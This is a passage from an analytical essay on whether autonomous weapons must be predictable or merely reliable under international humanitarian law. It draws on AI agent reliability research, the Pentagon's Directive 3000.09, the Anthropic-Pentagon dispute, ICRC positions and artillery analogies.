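Brier scores, where lower is better, show that the recogniser is easier to predict on the busy road but the effects of strikes are harder to predict. A user who forecasts whether the recogniser will be right about the next vehicle, using the accuracy figures in the table, scores 0.012 on the quiet road and 0.010 on the busy one. For whether the next strike will hit a tank, the right forecast is 0.83 on the quiet road, which scores 0.14, and 0.49 on the busy road, which scores 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 every time. A user who thinks the busy road has 200 civilian vehicles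 when it has 1,000 will still forecast 0.83 and score 0.36.

The total harm is easier to foresee than the result of any one strike. If the weapon's mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that it hits no civilian vehicles is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, on the quiet road and about 1 in 23,000 on the busy road. A user who knows the traffic on the busy road can be practically certain that the weapon will hit civilian vehicles, and can expect it to hit around ten, but cannot say which strikes will hit them. The weapon's effects can therefore be predictable even when they are bad. Proportionality depends on the expected harm, so the user has to weigh the total.

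Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic. The 1% might consist entirely of one model of truck that the recogniser always mistakes for a tank, much as recogniser B always fails under trees. A relief convoy of 20 such trucks would then suffer 20 strikes, when a user relying on the average rate would have expected 0.2.

### Consistency and confidence in AI agents

AI researchers have recently started to measure similar properties in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an average success rate leaves out too much, because two models with the same accuracy may fail in completely different ways. One may always fail on the same identifiable tasks, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

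The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. One set simulates airline customer service, and the other, called GAIA, has questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. They calculated twelve measures from the results, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

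Outcome consistency best separates the two recognisers. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. Consistency on a task is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose A has a 95% chance of classifying any given vehicle correctly on each attempt, regardless of its earlier answers. Its consistency is (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81. B is wrong more often than A, but it always gives the same answer for a given vehicle, so it scores 1.

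A recogniser that mistakes the same ambulance for a tank on every pass can thus get a high score. The project's public results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists a real agent that completes only 17% of its tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The measure is useful for weapons because testers have a chance of finding errors that repeat, but it does not show whether those errors are tolerable.

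According to Princeton, the preprint's formula for consistency gave a task a score of 0 unless all its runs had the same outcome. A model that succeeded in four out of five runs therefore scored 0, but scores 0.36 under the corrected formula. Consistency figures quoted from the preprint are thus too low. The corrected figures are still modest, and Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task.

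The researchers assess predictability by testing whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. After finishing a task, the agent rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. The researchers compute a Brier score from these ratings and subtract it from 1, so that higher is better. They also split the result into calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so that tasks rated at 80% succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination means that successes get higher ratings than failures, and guessing would score 0.5.

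The user of B who did not know its weakness forecast 0.85 for every vehicle. Those forecasts were perfectly calibrated, since 85% of the verdicts were right, but they had no discrimination because they were all the same. Something similar seems to be happening with AI agents. Their calibration has improved noticeably, but their discrimination has generally improved only on the customer-service tasks and not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. One agent on the tracker completes 80% of its tasks and has a discrimination of 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which tasks it got wrong.

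A weapon with good discrimination could hold fire on doubtful matches or refer them to a person. That would be valuable, but it would not make the weapon predictable in the sense that matters to a user. The machine makes the forecast, and does so after the task, whereas a user has to decide at activation. The machine's confidence also covers only the match with its profile, not who is inside the vehicle.

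Rabanser and colleagues also treat predictability as a part of reliability. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. This is partly a matter of wording, but an average lets a high value for one property offset a low value for another, and the example of the two recognisers shows why a user would want to see the values separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would otherwise look fine. The same argument seems to apply to the predictability of a weapon.

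They acknowledge that their scores are far from measuring reliability in the engineer's sense, which requires an agreed meaning of failure, known operating conditions and a known mix of demands on the system. They think none of these is settled for AI agents. In the road example, the mix of demands is the traffic. Without knowing it, nobody can calculate from the rates of 95% and 1% what share of strikes will hit civilians.

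They consider the objection that better models will make all this unnecessary, because a model that is always right is also consistent and can correctly predict its own success. They reply that current models are far from that point. For imperfect models, they distinguish tools whose output a person reviews from systems that act directly. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the rest of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

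### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether AI models can answer easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 questions are grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given four chances, they solved every family. But they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

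Requiring repeated success can change which system looks better. Suppose each recogniser classifies every vehicle four times and succeeds only if it is right all four times. A succeeds on 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of vehicles. B still succeeds on 85%, because its answer for a given vehicle never changes. A is now about four percentage points behind B, having been ten points ahead when each vehicle was classified once.

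A system that makes the same error every time scores well on outcome consistency but not on this measure, which is therefore closer to what an armed force would want from a weapon that must make the same judgement thousands of times. Testing close variants also helps expose weaknesses like B's, since one variant might put the vehicle under a tree. But the score treats all errors alike, so testers of a weapon would need to calculate it separately for tanks and for civilian vehicles.

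Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four attempts, and kept those where a failure would look absurd to people. This method is useful for finding weaknesses but poor for estimating how often they matter, so the 86% is not a failure rate for everyday use, let alone for targeting. The models are also general-purpose, not target recognisers.

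Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), the most common visual errors were misjudging position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The concentration of visual errors is a little less striking given that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image.

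*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, offers some evidence that such errors are systematic like B's rather than scattered like A's. Eight models from different families each attempted its 2,876 items three times, and all eight got the same 461 items (16%) wrong on every attempt. Random mistakes would hardly ever coincide this often. If target recognisers make the same errors as each other in this way, adding a second recogniser from another maker as a check would not help with the targets that both get wrong.

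Systematic errors are predictable in principle, but to predict them from a list of 461 failed pictures, someone has to work out what the pictures have in common and give the user a rule they can apply in the field, such as "it fails under trees".

Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Kelly and colleagues asked people to forecast what a system would do before it started. An armed force could collect such forecasts fairly cheaply during exercises. Before each trial, the officers who would use the weapon could write down what they expect it to strike, how many times, and how sure they are. Comparing those forecasts with the results would directly measure how well the people accountable for the weapon's effects can predict them.

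## The view that tested reliability is enough

An armed force that has tested a weapon thoroughly may see no need to ask its officers for forecasts. Suppose the weapon hit the right targets in thousands of trials, more often than the crews and weapons it would replace. On this view, an officer may then use it even if nobody can say how it recognises them, and refusing to use it might be the less responsible choice.

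### The argument from performance

The rules of IHL on attacks concern what people may attack and how much civilian harm they may expect to cause, not how a weapon's software works. Proportionality depends on foreseeable harm rather than results. This supports the argument for relying on tested reliability, since a test record is evidence about expected harm that a commander can have before the attack. So does the duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm. If two weapons would destroy the same tanks and one would probably kill fewer civilians, a commander who picks the other because its workings are easier to explain needs a good reason.

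Doctors already rely on tested performance. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century without being sure why it works. They have also been misled by plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer, and dying more often, than those who were not.

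Defenders of opaque diagnostic software conclude that where people know little about causes, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two programs because that program doesn't explain its results, some patients will go undiagnosed. Critics reply that accuracy helps patients only if doctors interpret the output well and patients accept it, so a less accurate program that people understand may do more good. This reply also applies to a weapon with a human supervisor, who has to interpret its output, but much less to a weapon that nobody supervises.

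Commanders also trust soldiers and dogs without being able to inspect their brains. Put formally, the argument runs as follows:

1. IHL limits what people may attack and how much civilian harm they may expect to cause, but does not require them to know how a weapon's software works.
2. Tests can show how often a weapon strikes lawful targets and how often it strikes protected people and objects, even if nobody can explain the individual strikes.
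3. If a weapon does better on both counts than the available alternatives, its user can expect less civilian harm for the same military gain.
4. A user who chooses, on good evidence, the means that should do the least wrongful harm has acted responsibly.
5. Therefore a user may activate such a weapon without understanding it, and can answer for its strikes by pointing to the evidence.

The second premise requires more than reliability in the engineer's sense, which the munition in the bus case may well have had. Testers would also need to know who was riding the buses to find out how often it would kill soldiers rather than commuters. The civilian share of strikes depends on the traffic, as in the worked example. A defender of the argument therefore has to test the weapon in surroundings like those of the planned attack, or combine its error rates with a good estimate of who will be there.

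The comparison with soldiers is also weaker than it looks. A commander can ask a soldier why he fired, and a court can try him for it, so his record only has to justify sending him. Because a weapon cannot answer for its actions, its record has to justify more than the decision to deploy it. Dogs are a closer comparison, and they are central to the most detailed philosophical case against requiring explanations from military AI.

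### Explanations and dog handlers

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explainability mainly helps the people who design and repair a system, and is much less relevant to the people who use it in combat. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals has no hidden workings to explain, and a soldier who knows when it will and won't work can use it responsibly without an engineer's knowledge of it. Even opaque software may be harmless in some settings. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition between AI pilots, the software outperformed humans in several respects. Nobody could fully explain its manoeuvres, but a dogfight between jets offers few chances to attack the wrong target.

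If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. Explanations given beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might encounter a target, so they would be either too long to use or incomplete. Where a human does supervise, a bad explanation can do harm. Wood borrows an example from work on image recognition, in which two heatmaps marked the parts of the same photograph that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky and for a transverse flute. The heatmaps looked almost the same, but an operator who had seen only the husky heatmap might have found it convincing.

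He also worries that armed forces could come to treat explainability as a formality. Commanders might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate any similar system, and cut the training that would have taught operators each system's quirks.

Defenders of the view that tested reliability is enough can use much of this, but none of it amounts to that view. Instead of explanations, Wood wants a human handler who has trained with the particular system and can predict what it will do. His example is his own dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing. One means Buddy thinks there might be food nearby, and another means he knows there is and wants to get to it first. Wood and his wife can tell these apart, but a stranger could not, even after reading a description of all six. An animal psychologist might know more about why dogs behave as they do and still predict Buddy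 less well than his handler does.

A dog handler's knowledge is therefore quite different from a test certificate. A large part of a certificate's appeal is that it can go to a lieutenant who has never seen the weapon before. On Wood's account, that lieutenant should not be the one to deploy the weapon. Wood thinks it reasonable to hold handlers responsible for their dogs' mistakes, but part of their job is to recognise the situations in which a dog may misbehave.

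It is unclear how far this applies to a munition that flies once and destroys itself. An operator cannot spend years with it. But identical copies running the same software should behave much more alike than two dogs do, so practice with one would teach the operator something about the next. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith, that they set their weapons to miss some targets rather than hit the wrong ones, and that the software does not learn during use. His argument gives little support to anyone who drops those assumptions.

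### Better on average, worse for ambulances

An average error rate does not show which cases go wrong. Suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles use a road, 20 of them ambulances. Human crews mistake 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones, whatever the type. An autonomous weapon that destroys just as many tanks makes this mistake with only 0.5% of ordinary civilian vehicles, but with 25% of ambulances, perhaps because of their boxy shape.

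| | Ordinary civilian vehicles struck (of 980) | Ambulances struck (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 19.6 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Autonomous weapon | 4.9 | 5 | 9.9 |

The weapon makes half as many mistaken strikes as the crews, so it is the better choice by the argument from performance. But it is more than twelve times as likely as the crews to hit an ambulance.

A defender of tested reliability can accept this and still choose the weapon, because crews would strike about ten more civilian vehicles. That is a serious point, and people who find the weapon repugnant should say how many extra strikes they would accept to avoid it. The defender can also ask testers to report the error rate for ambulances separately. Commanders could then use crews near hospitals and the weapon elsewhere, which would result in fewer civilian vehicles struck than using either alone.

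The second reply seems right, but it changes the view. A commander who keeps the weapon away from hospitals is relying on its predictability as well as its failure rate, like the user who knew recogniser B's weakness. Testers also can't report a separate rate for a category nobody thought of. If nobody thought of ambulances, the record would show a weapon twice as good as the crews.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

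A failure rate also holds only for the conditions in which testers measured it, and they may not know all of those conditions. A neural network trained on pneumonia cases predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The prediction was accurate as long as hospitals kept doing this. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

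A sentry gun might almost never fire at civilians during two years at the edge of a military base because its software is very good at recognising them, or because the fence and warning signs keep nearly all of them away. The record alone would not show which explanation is right, so an army that moved the gun to a village road because of that record would risk shooting civilians whom the software fails to recognise.

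Defenders of opaque medical software reply that regulators should approve a program only for the tasks on which it has been validated, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. They also say that developers should look for the conditions in which the program becomes inaccurate, and that hospitals should keep checking it after they start using it. By this standard, hospitals could use the pneumonia program only to predict deaths under existing care.

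The same discipline would help with weapons, but it is harder to maintain. An enemy has good reason to find out what fools a weapon and exploit it, whereas few people try to make a diagnostic program fail. Somebody also has to notice when conditions have changed in a way that matters. Snow, new paint on the trucks or a different season's crops might ruin a recogniser's accuracy or might not affect it. Testers cannot try every combination, so they need some idea of what the recogniser relies on to choose which to try. The user may not need that understanding, but the argument from performance works only if somebody has enough of it to judge which new conditions the test record still applies to. Whether tests can predict performance in combat is a separate, empirical question.

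### What the Pentagon requires

The United States strongly emphasizes testing, but its written policy requires much more than tested reliability. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests during development and under operational conditions. These checks and tests must provide "sufficient confidence" in several things, and the directive also sets requirements for the weapon's design.

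| Requirement in the directive | Property it covers |
|---|---|
| Weapons function "as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt | Technical predictability, and reliability in part |
| They are robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures | Reliability |
| They complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator | Predictability of effects, but only as to when and where |
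| Interfaces are "readily understandable to trained operators" | Understandability, mainly of the controls and the system's status |
| Technologies and data sources are transparent to, auditable by and explainable by relevant personnel | Explainability, and traceability in part |

A weapon with an excellent record that no one can explain would meet the second requirement and perhaps the first, but would have trouble meeting the last. The wording of the last requirement is open to argument, however, because what counts as "appropriate" depends on the possible consequences of a mistake, and "relevant personnel" might mean engineers rather than the officer who activates the weapon. No row requires the user to foresee what the weapon will strike.

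The policy does not put a number on sufficient confidence either. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming weapons. Officials must review a later version again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to put it outside the earlier approval. This requirement is a sensible response to changing conditions, provided somebody recognises that a change is substantial.

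The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this means that a person has to assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate without manual control. A test record could inform that judgement but could hardly replace it, because it contains nothing about the surroundings on the day the weapon is used.

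The 2023 text may not last. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but no new version appears to be public as of early December 2026. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest that outsiders can examine, though it is uncertain whether all of it still applies. By law the secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress of any change within 30 days. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing and evaluation. Anyone who thinks testing is enough should find that change the most worrying, because their whole case for using an opaque weapon rests on the tests.

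Written requirements also aren't always followed. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reported on a congressional watchdog's findings that October. Officials had acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines.

### Whether anyone must be able to trace a strike

A defender of the argument from performance can treat traceability like explainability, since none of IHL's three rules on attacks expressly requires it. On this reading, tracing may be good policy, but a strike is not unlawful merely because nobody can trace it.

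This is a plausible reading of those rules, but they are hard to enforce if investigators cannot tell whether a faulty sensor, a careless target profile or a reckless activation led to a strike. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024) describes a SIPRI exercise in which experts, many of them from governments, seemed to agree that states should restrict or prohibit weapons that prevent accountability.

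An armed force that relies on a weapon's tested performance still has to trace the causes of some strikes. The weapon's record will soon be out of date unless it includes strikes in combat. To learn from a bad strike, the force has to establish what the weapon hit and whether the software, the target profile or the user's choice of location was at fault. Otherwise it cannot tell whether to correct the failure rate, rewrite the profile or retrain the user.

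### When the objection is that the weapon is unreliable

Early in 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the same standard of performance to argue against fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models, but Anthropic refused to allow two, including fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a February statement that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. As of April, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using such AI models in any autonomous weapon.

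In his objection, Amodei accepts much of the argument from performance. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might be critical for national defence, and that his company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. The disagreement is therefore partly about measured reliability, and the objection weakens as reliability rises. Anyone who relies on the objection should be prepared to state the failure rate at which they would withdraw it.

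Amodei's second reason, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), was that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained troops. This could be another point about performance. Good judgement includes holding fire when a column of soldiers starts to surrender, and testers could stage surrenders and count how often a weapon fires. If weapons came to do this better than troops, the second reason would weaken along with the first. But he could also mean that a person ought to make the judgement however well a machine would do, in which case no test result would settle the matter. His wording mostly fits the first reading. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* quotes him as adding that the weapons needed guardrails "which don't exist today".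 This suggests that he would reconsider if somebody built them.

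## The view that the user must be able to foresee the effects

The ICRC holds that a user must be able to foresee a weapon's effects in the place and period of the attack, and that states should ban weapons whose effects nobody can foresee. A weapon could meet any failure rate that Amodei might name, and its user might still be unable to tell what it will strike. On the ICRC's reasoning, activating such a weapon would break the law, whatever its test record.

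### The legal argument

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC argues that people have to apply the rules on attacks because states and armed groups are abstractions. Some of the rules expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Applying them takes judgement about a particular situation. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from an army base loses protection from attack while doing so if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if the aim is personal gain. The ICRC holds that nobody could write this sort of difference into a target profile.

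With an autonomous weapon, people must make these judgements before activation, since nobody intervenes afterwards. The rules govern "attacks", but it is unclear whether a weapon that strikes six vehicles in an afternoon makes one attack or six, and whether an attack begins at activation or only when the weapon finds a target. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on both points, and proposes that each engagement is a separate attack and that all of them begin at activation. In support, it cites a 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually apply to attacks take effect when a soldier lays the mine.

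The ICRC requires the user to anticipate every possible strike because a user who cannot anticipate what might trigger the weapon cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects. The ICRC compares this to "blind firing". IHL prohibits such attacks as indiscriminate. It also prohibits weapons that are "indiscriminate by nature", meaning that in normal use nobody could direct them or limit their effects as the law requires. A weapon whose design prevents any user from foreseeing its effects is therefore unlawful in itself. A more predictable weapon is unlawful only when the particular user cannot sufficiently foresee its effects in the place where it is used.

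The ICRC gives two examples of indiscriminate attacks with weapons that may be lawful in other circumstances. In one, the user launches a weapon against enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In the other, the user activates a weapon without knowing what could trigger it besides the intended target. The first user is wrong to launch because they can foresee strikes on civilian vehicles. Users need this foresight to know when to hold back, but it does not make an attack lawful on its own.

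In the bus case, then, the user should have asked at six in the morning when the army would return the bus. If there was no way to find out, that was a reason not to activate the munition. Additional Protocol I presumes, in cases of doubt, that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes are civilian. So the user still has to answer for the passengers' deaths despite not foreseeing them, at least as a matter of legal duty, because the user activated the weapon without enough foresight.

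The ICRC does not specify how certain a user must be that a weapon's strikes will comply with the law. It writes that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply. Taken literally, this would rule out every weapon with an error rate above zero, including the air defence guns that the ICRC treats as acceptable. The intended standard must be the milder one it gives elsewhere, which asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" and only requires users to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

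It is also doubtful whether anyone can judge a strike properly hours in advance. *Meaningful human command* (2023) borrows a model from medicine, where patients write directives about the treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. It proposes that decision makers work with a system through development, exercises and trials until they are confident that it can identify legitimate targets, and then record their decisions as an "advance control directive". Patients decide about kinds of situation without foreseeing every illness, and decision makers would presumably have to anticipate "every possible strike" in the same way. But once the weapon is in the air, nobody interprets the commander's directive the way a doctor can interpret a patient's at the bedside.

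The ICRC accepts that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers have a continuing duty to cancel the attack if they learn that the target is protected. This is in tension with its claim that people can make the legal assessments only before activation. It brings the ICRC closer than it may want to be to Sari's view that the duty to verify a target continues until the weapon is about to hit it.

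### What "expected" harm requires

The wording of the proportionality rule supports the ICRC's argument, because users must forecast the harm that "may be expected" from an attack. A user who has no idea what the weapon will hit cannot apply the rule, even if the strike happens to kill nobody. The forecast must also include reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as harm to hospital patients if a strike near a substation could cut off the hospital's electricity.

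The user must also forecast the military advantage. The law counts only concrete and direct advantage, not speculative gains, and a target's value changes with the battle around it. Destroying a tank on its way to a bridge that both armies need may justify considerable risk, but destroying an identical tank the next day, after the bridge has fallen, may justify very little.

But the word "expected" also supports the view that probabilities are enough. In statistics, an expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and a person can calculate it without knowing which outcome will occur. The user on the busy road in the worked example could expect about ten mistaken strikes on civilian vehicles without knowing which vehicles the weapon would hit.

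Whether the user may weigh such a total depends on what counts as one attack. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that military advantage must be assessed for an attack as a whole, and the American law of war manual sets out a similar view. The ICRC allows this where the strikes belong together, as when several loitering munitions attack the radars of a single air defence system. Otherwise, it says, the user must justify each strike separately. On the busy road, a user who may add the strikes together can forecast fairly firmly about ten civilian vehicles for nine or ten tanks, but one who must justify each strike separately can predict the next target little better than by chance. The attack would be unlawful on the ICRC's view either way, because the user expects civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon. On an emptier road, though, whether the user knows enough could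 depend on how the strikes are counted.

Defenders of tested performance will ask why this matters if the weapon still kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. The ICRC (2021) had already replied in an earlier position paper that the comparison should be between people who choose the specific targets of their weapons and people who do not, rather than between humans and machines. That correction is fair, but the ICRC also asserted that autonomous weapons make it harder, never easier, to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. This empirical claim probably isn't true of every alternative. For example, an army that wants to stop tanks at a wood might otherwise shell the whole wood, and the effects of that could be harder to limit.

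The ICRC's better reply is based on the duty to take precautions. If another available weapon would have let a person stop the strike in time, the attacker may have been obliged to use it. Choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one.

### From a call for limits to a proposed ban

The ICRC had urged states to agree limits on autonomous weapons since 2015, but at first it left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it called for new binding rules. It recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also recommended banning the use of autonomous weapons to target people and restricting the remaining autonomous weapons.

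The same paper conceded that the effects of all autonomous weapons are inherently somewhat unpredictable, since users do not choose the specific target, and that machine learning adds another kind of unpredictability, because people may be unable to predict how the weapon works in any environment. If all these weapons are unpredictable to some degree, the ban needs a threshold, and the only one in the text is the word "sufficiently".

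In its 2021 paper, the ICRC also argued that if users could not reasonably anticipate what would trigger a strike, they could not explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person in a way that would allow violators to be held to account. This seems only partly right, because investigators can often explain what nobody foresaw. They might find in a sensor log, for example, that the weapon classified a row of hot radiators as people. That would establish the cause of the strike, but to show that the user should have expected it, investigators would also need to know what the user could have foreseen.

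In 2023 the ICRC's president and the United Nations secretary-general jointly called on states to finish negotiating new rules by 2026. The October 2025 paper kept the proposed ban and divided it in two. The first part covers weapons whose design makes their effects too hard to understand, predict and explain. The second covers uses in which the user cannot be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. The ICRC said that weapons that incorporate machine learning, and certain swarms, were likely to have unpredictable effects.

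### "And" or "or"

The wording of the proposed ban varies. The recommendations in both editions of the paper use "understood, predicted and explained", as in 2021. The summary added to the reissue uses "or" instead, in a request that states prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained".

Many readers would guess that "or" makes the ban wider. In strict logic it makes the ban narrower. If U, P and E stand for a weapon being sufficiently understood, predicted and explained, the two versions are:

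"and": the ban applies if not (U and P and E), so the lack of any one is enough

"or": the ban applies if not (U or P or E), so the weapon must lack all three

The table shows both applied to some of the weapons rated earlier. "Predicted" refers to the weapon's effects, "understood" to how it works, and "explained" to whether someone could afterwards give the reasons for a strike.

| Weapon and situation | Understood | Predicted | Explained | Does the "and" ban apply? | Does the "or" ban apply? |
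|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in open sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same kind of gun with a learned model that gives no reasons | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anti-personnel mine on a shared path | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swarm that goes on learning during an attack on a town | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Read strictly, the "or" version would permit the mine, but the ICRC can hardly have meant that, since it treats mines as a leading example of indiscriminate harm. In everyday English, "cannot be understood, predicted or explained" can also mean that at least one of the three is impossible, which gives the same result as the strict "and". The body of the paper uses "or" in this looser way when it says that nobody could lawfully use a weapon that leaves its user unable to "understand, predict or explain" its output. The ICRC therefore probably regards all three as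 necessary. Negotiators could remove the doubt by listing the three properties and stating that a weapon must have each of them.

Even then, the ban would still go further than the argument for it supports. Directing a weapon and limiting its effects require prediction. Understanding the weapon may help a user to predict, and an explanation may help a court, but the argument about blind firing does not show that either is necessary. The gun with the learned model is a difficult case for the ban because its crew can foresee that it will hit missiles, even though they cannot say how it recognises them.

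A second change in the wording affects that gun more than the choice of conjunction does. The 2021 ban concerned a weapon's "effects", while the 2025 paper's closing recommendations and the later summary refer to its "functioning and effects". The crew could probably explain the effects: the gun fired because a missile was coming. Explaining how a neural network functions is much harder. But the ICRC may not be asking for much. It says users must understand the weapon's sensors, target profile and risks of error, and compares this to knowing whether GPS or a laser guides a bomb, which matters because smoke can block a laser. A gun crew could know that much about a learned model without being able to follow its calculations. Whether opacity alone should make a weapon unlawful is a separate question.

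### How much care the user owes

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability has no natural threshold on which to base a ban. It is a matter of degree, and real weapons are unlikely to be completely predictable or completely unpredictable. They also argue that predictability should not be judged alone, because a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if it could do only negligible harm.

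This suggests a standard that rises with the stakes, and *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) proposes one for security uses of AI in general. It uses the term "predictability problem" for the difficulty of predicting what an AI system will do, and stresses that the problem applies to correct outputs as well as errors. A system can work exactly as designed and still produce a result that is formally correct but unwanted and impossible to foresee at deployment. The munition that struck the bus may have done something similar, since the bus still matched its target profile, and better error-checking would not have saved the passengers.

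Taddeo and colleagues doubt that developers can ever account for all the sources of error and emergent behaviour in a complex system. Instead of a ban, they recommend adapting the principle from British safety regulation that operators must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. The greater the impact of the decisions a system supports, the greater the duty of care on the people who design, develop and use it, and the less risk they may accept.

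In ethics, due care means that attackers must make a serious effort to spare civilians, not merely avoid aiming at them. Blanchard and Taddeo connected due care with unpredictability in their 2022 paper *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which Wood (2025) cites. Unpredictability makes due care harder to exercise and also makes more of it necessary. Commanders who know that shells will fall near a clinic can warn the staff, wait for night or move the guns. If they don't know whether a weapon will go anywhere near the clinic, they can't tell which of these efforts would help.

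Wood's conclusion in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is much less favourable to a ban. He argues that the principle of distinction limits when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket prohibition on any that exist now or will exist soon. He thinks it is more useful to ask when commanders must take greater care, which cannot be determined from the technology itself.

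A sliding standard seems better than a fixed one for a commander deciding about a single attack, but it is less attractive as a treaty rule because each state would assess the risk of its own weapons. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of many stakeholders to set the tolerable level of risk, but they admit that it is hard to say who belongs to the global community it would represent.

### Artillery also scatters

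Armies have long used weapons whose individual effects nobody can predict. Suppose half of a howitzer's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point, and the scatter follows the usual bell-shaped pattern in every direction. The chance that a shell lands more than r metres away is then:

P(miss distance > r) = 0.5^((r/50)²)

This gives a probability of about 6% that a shell will fall more than 100 metres away, 0.2% for 150 metres and 1 in 65,536 for 200 metres. The gunner knows these probabilities but not where the next shell will land. The law restricts where gunners may fire and forbids them to bombard a town as though it were one target, but it does not treat howitzers as indiscriminate by nature. If a known distribution is good enough for a howitzer, it may also be good enough for an autonomous weapon.

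In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus finds that some of the main ethical arguments against autonomous weapons also apply to established weapons. He still concludes that autonomous weapons are problematic at present because they are not predictable enough. If artillery is unpredictable in the same way, this argument applies to artillery too, and Leveringhaus, like the ICRC, needs to answer that objection.

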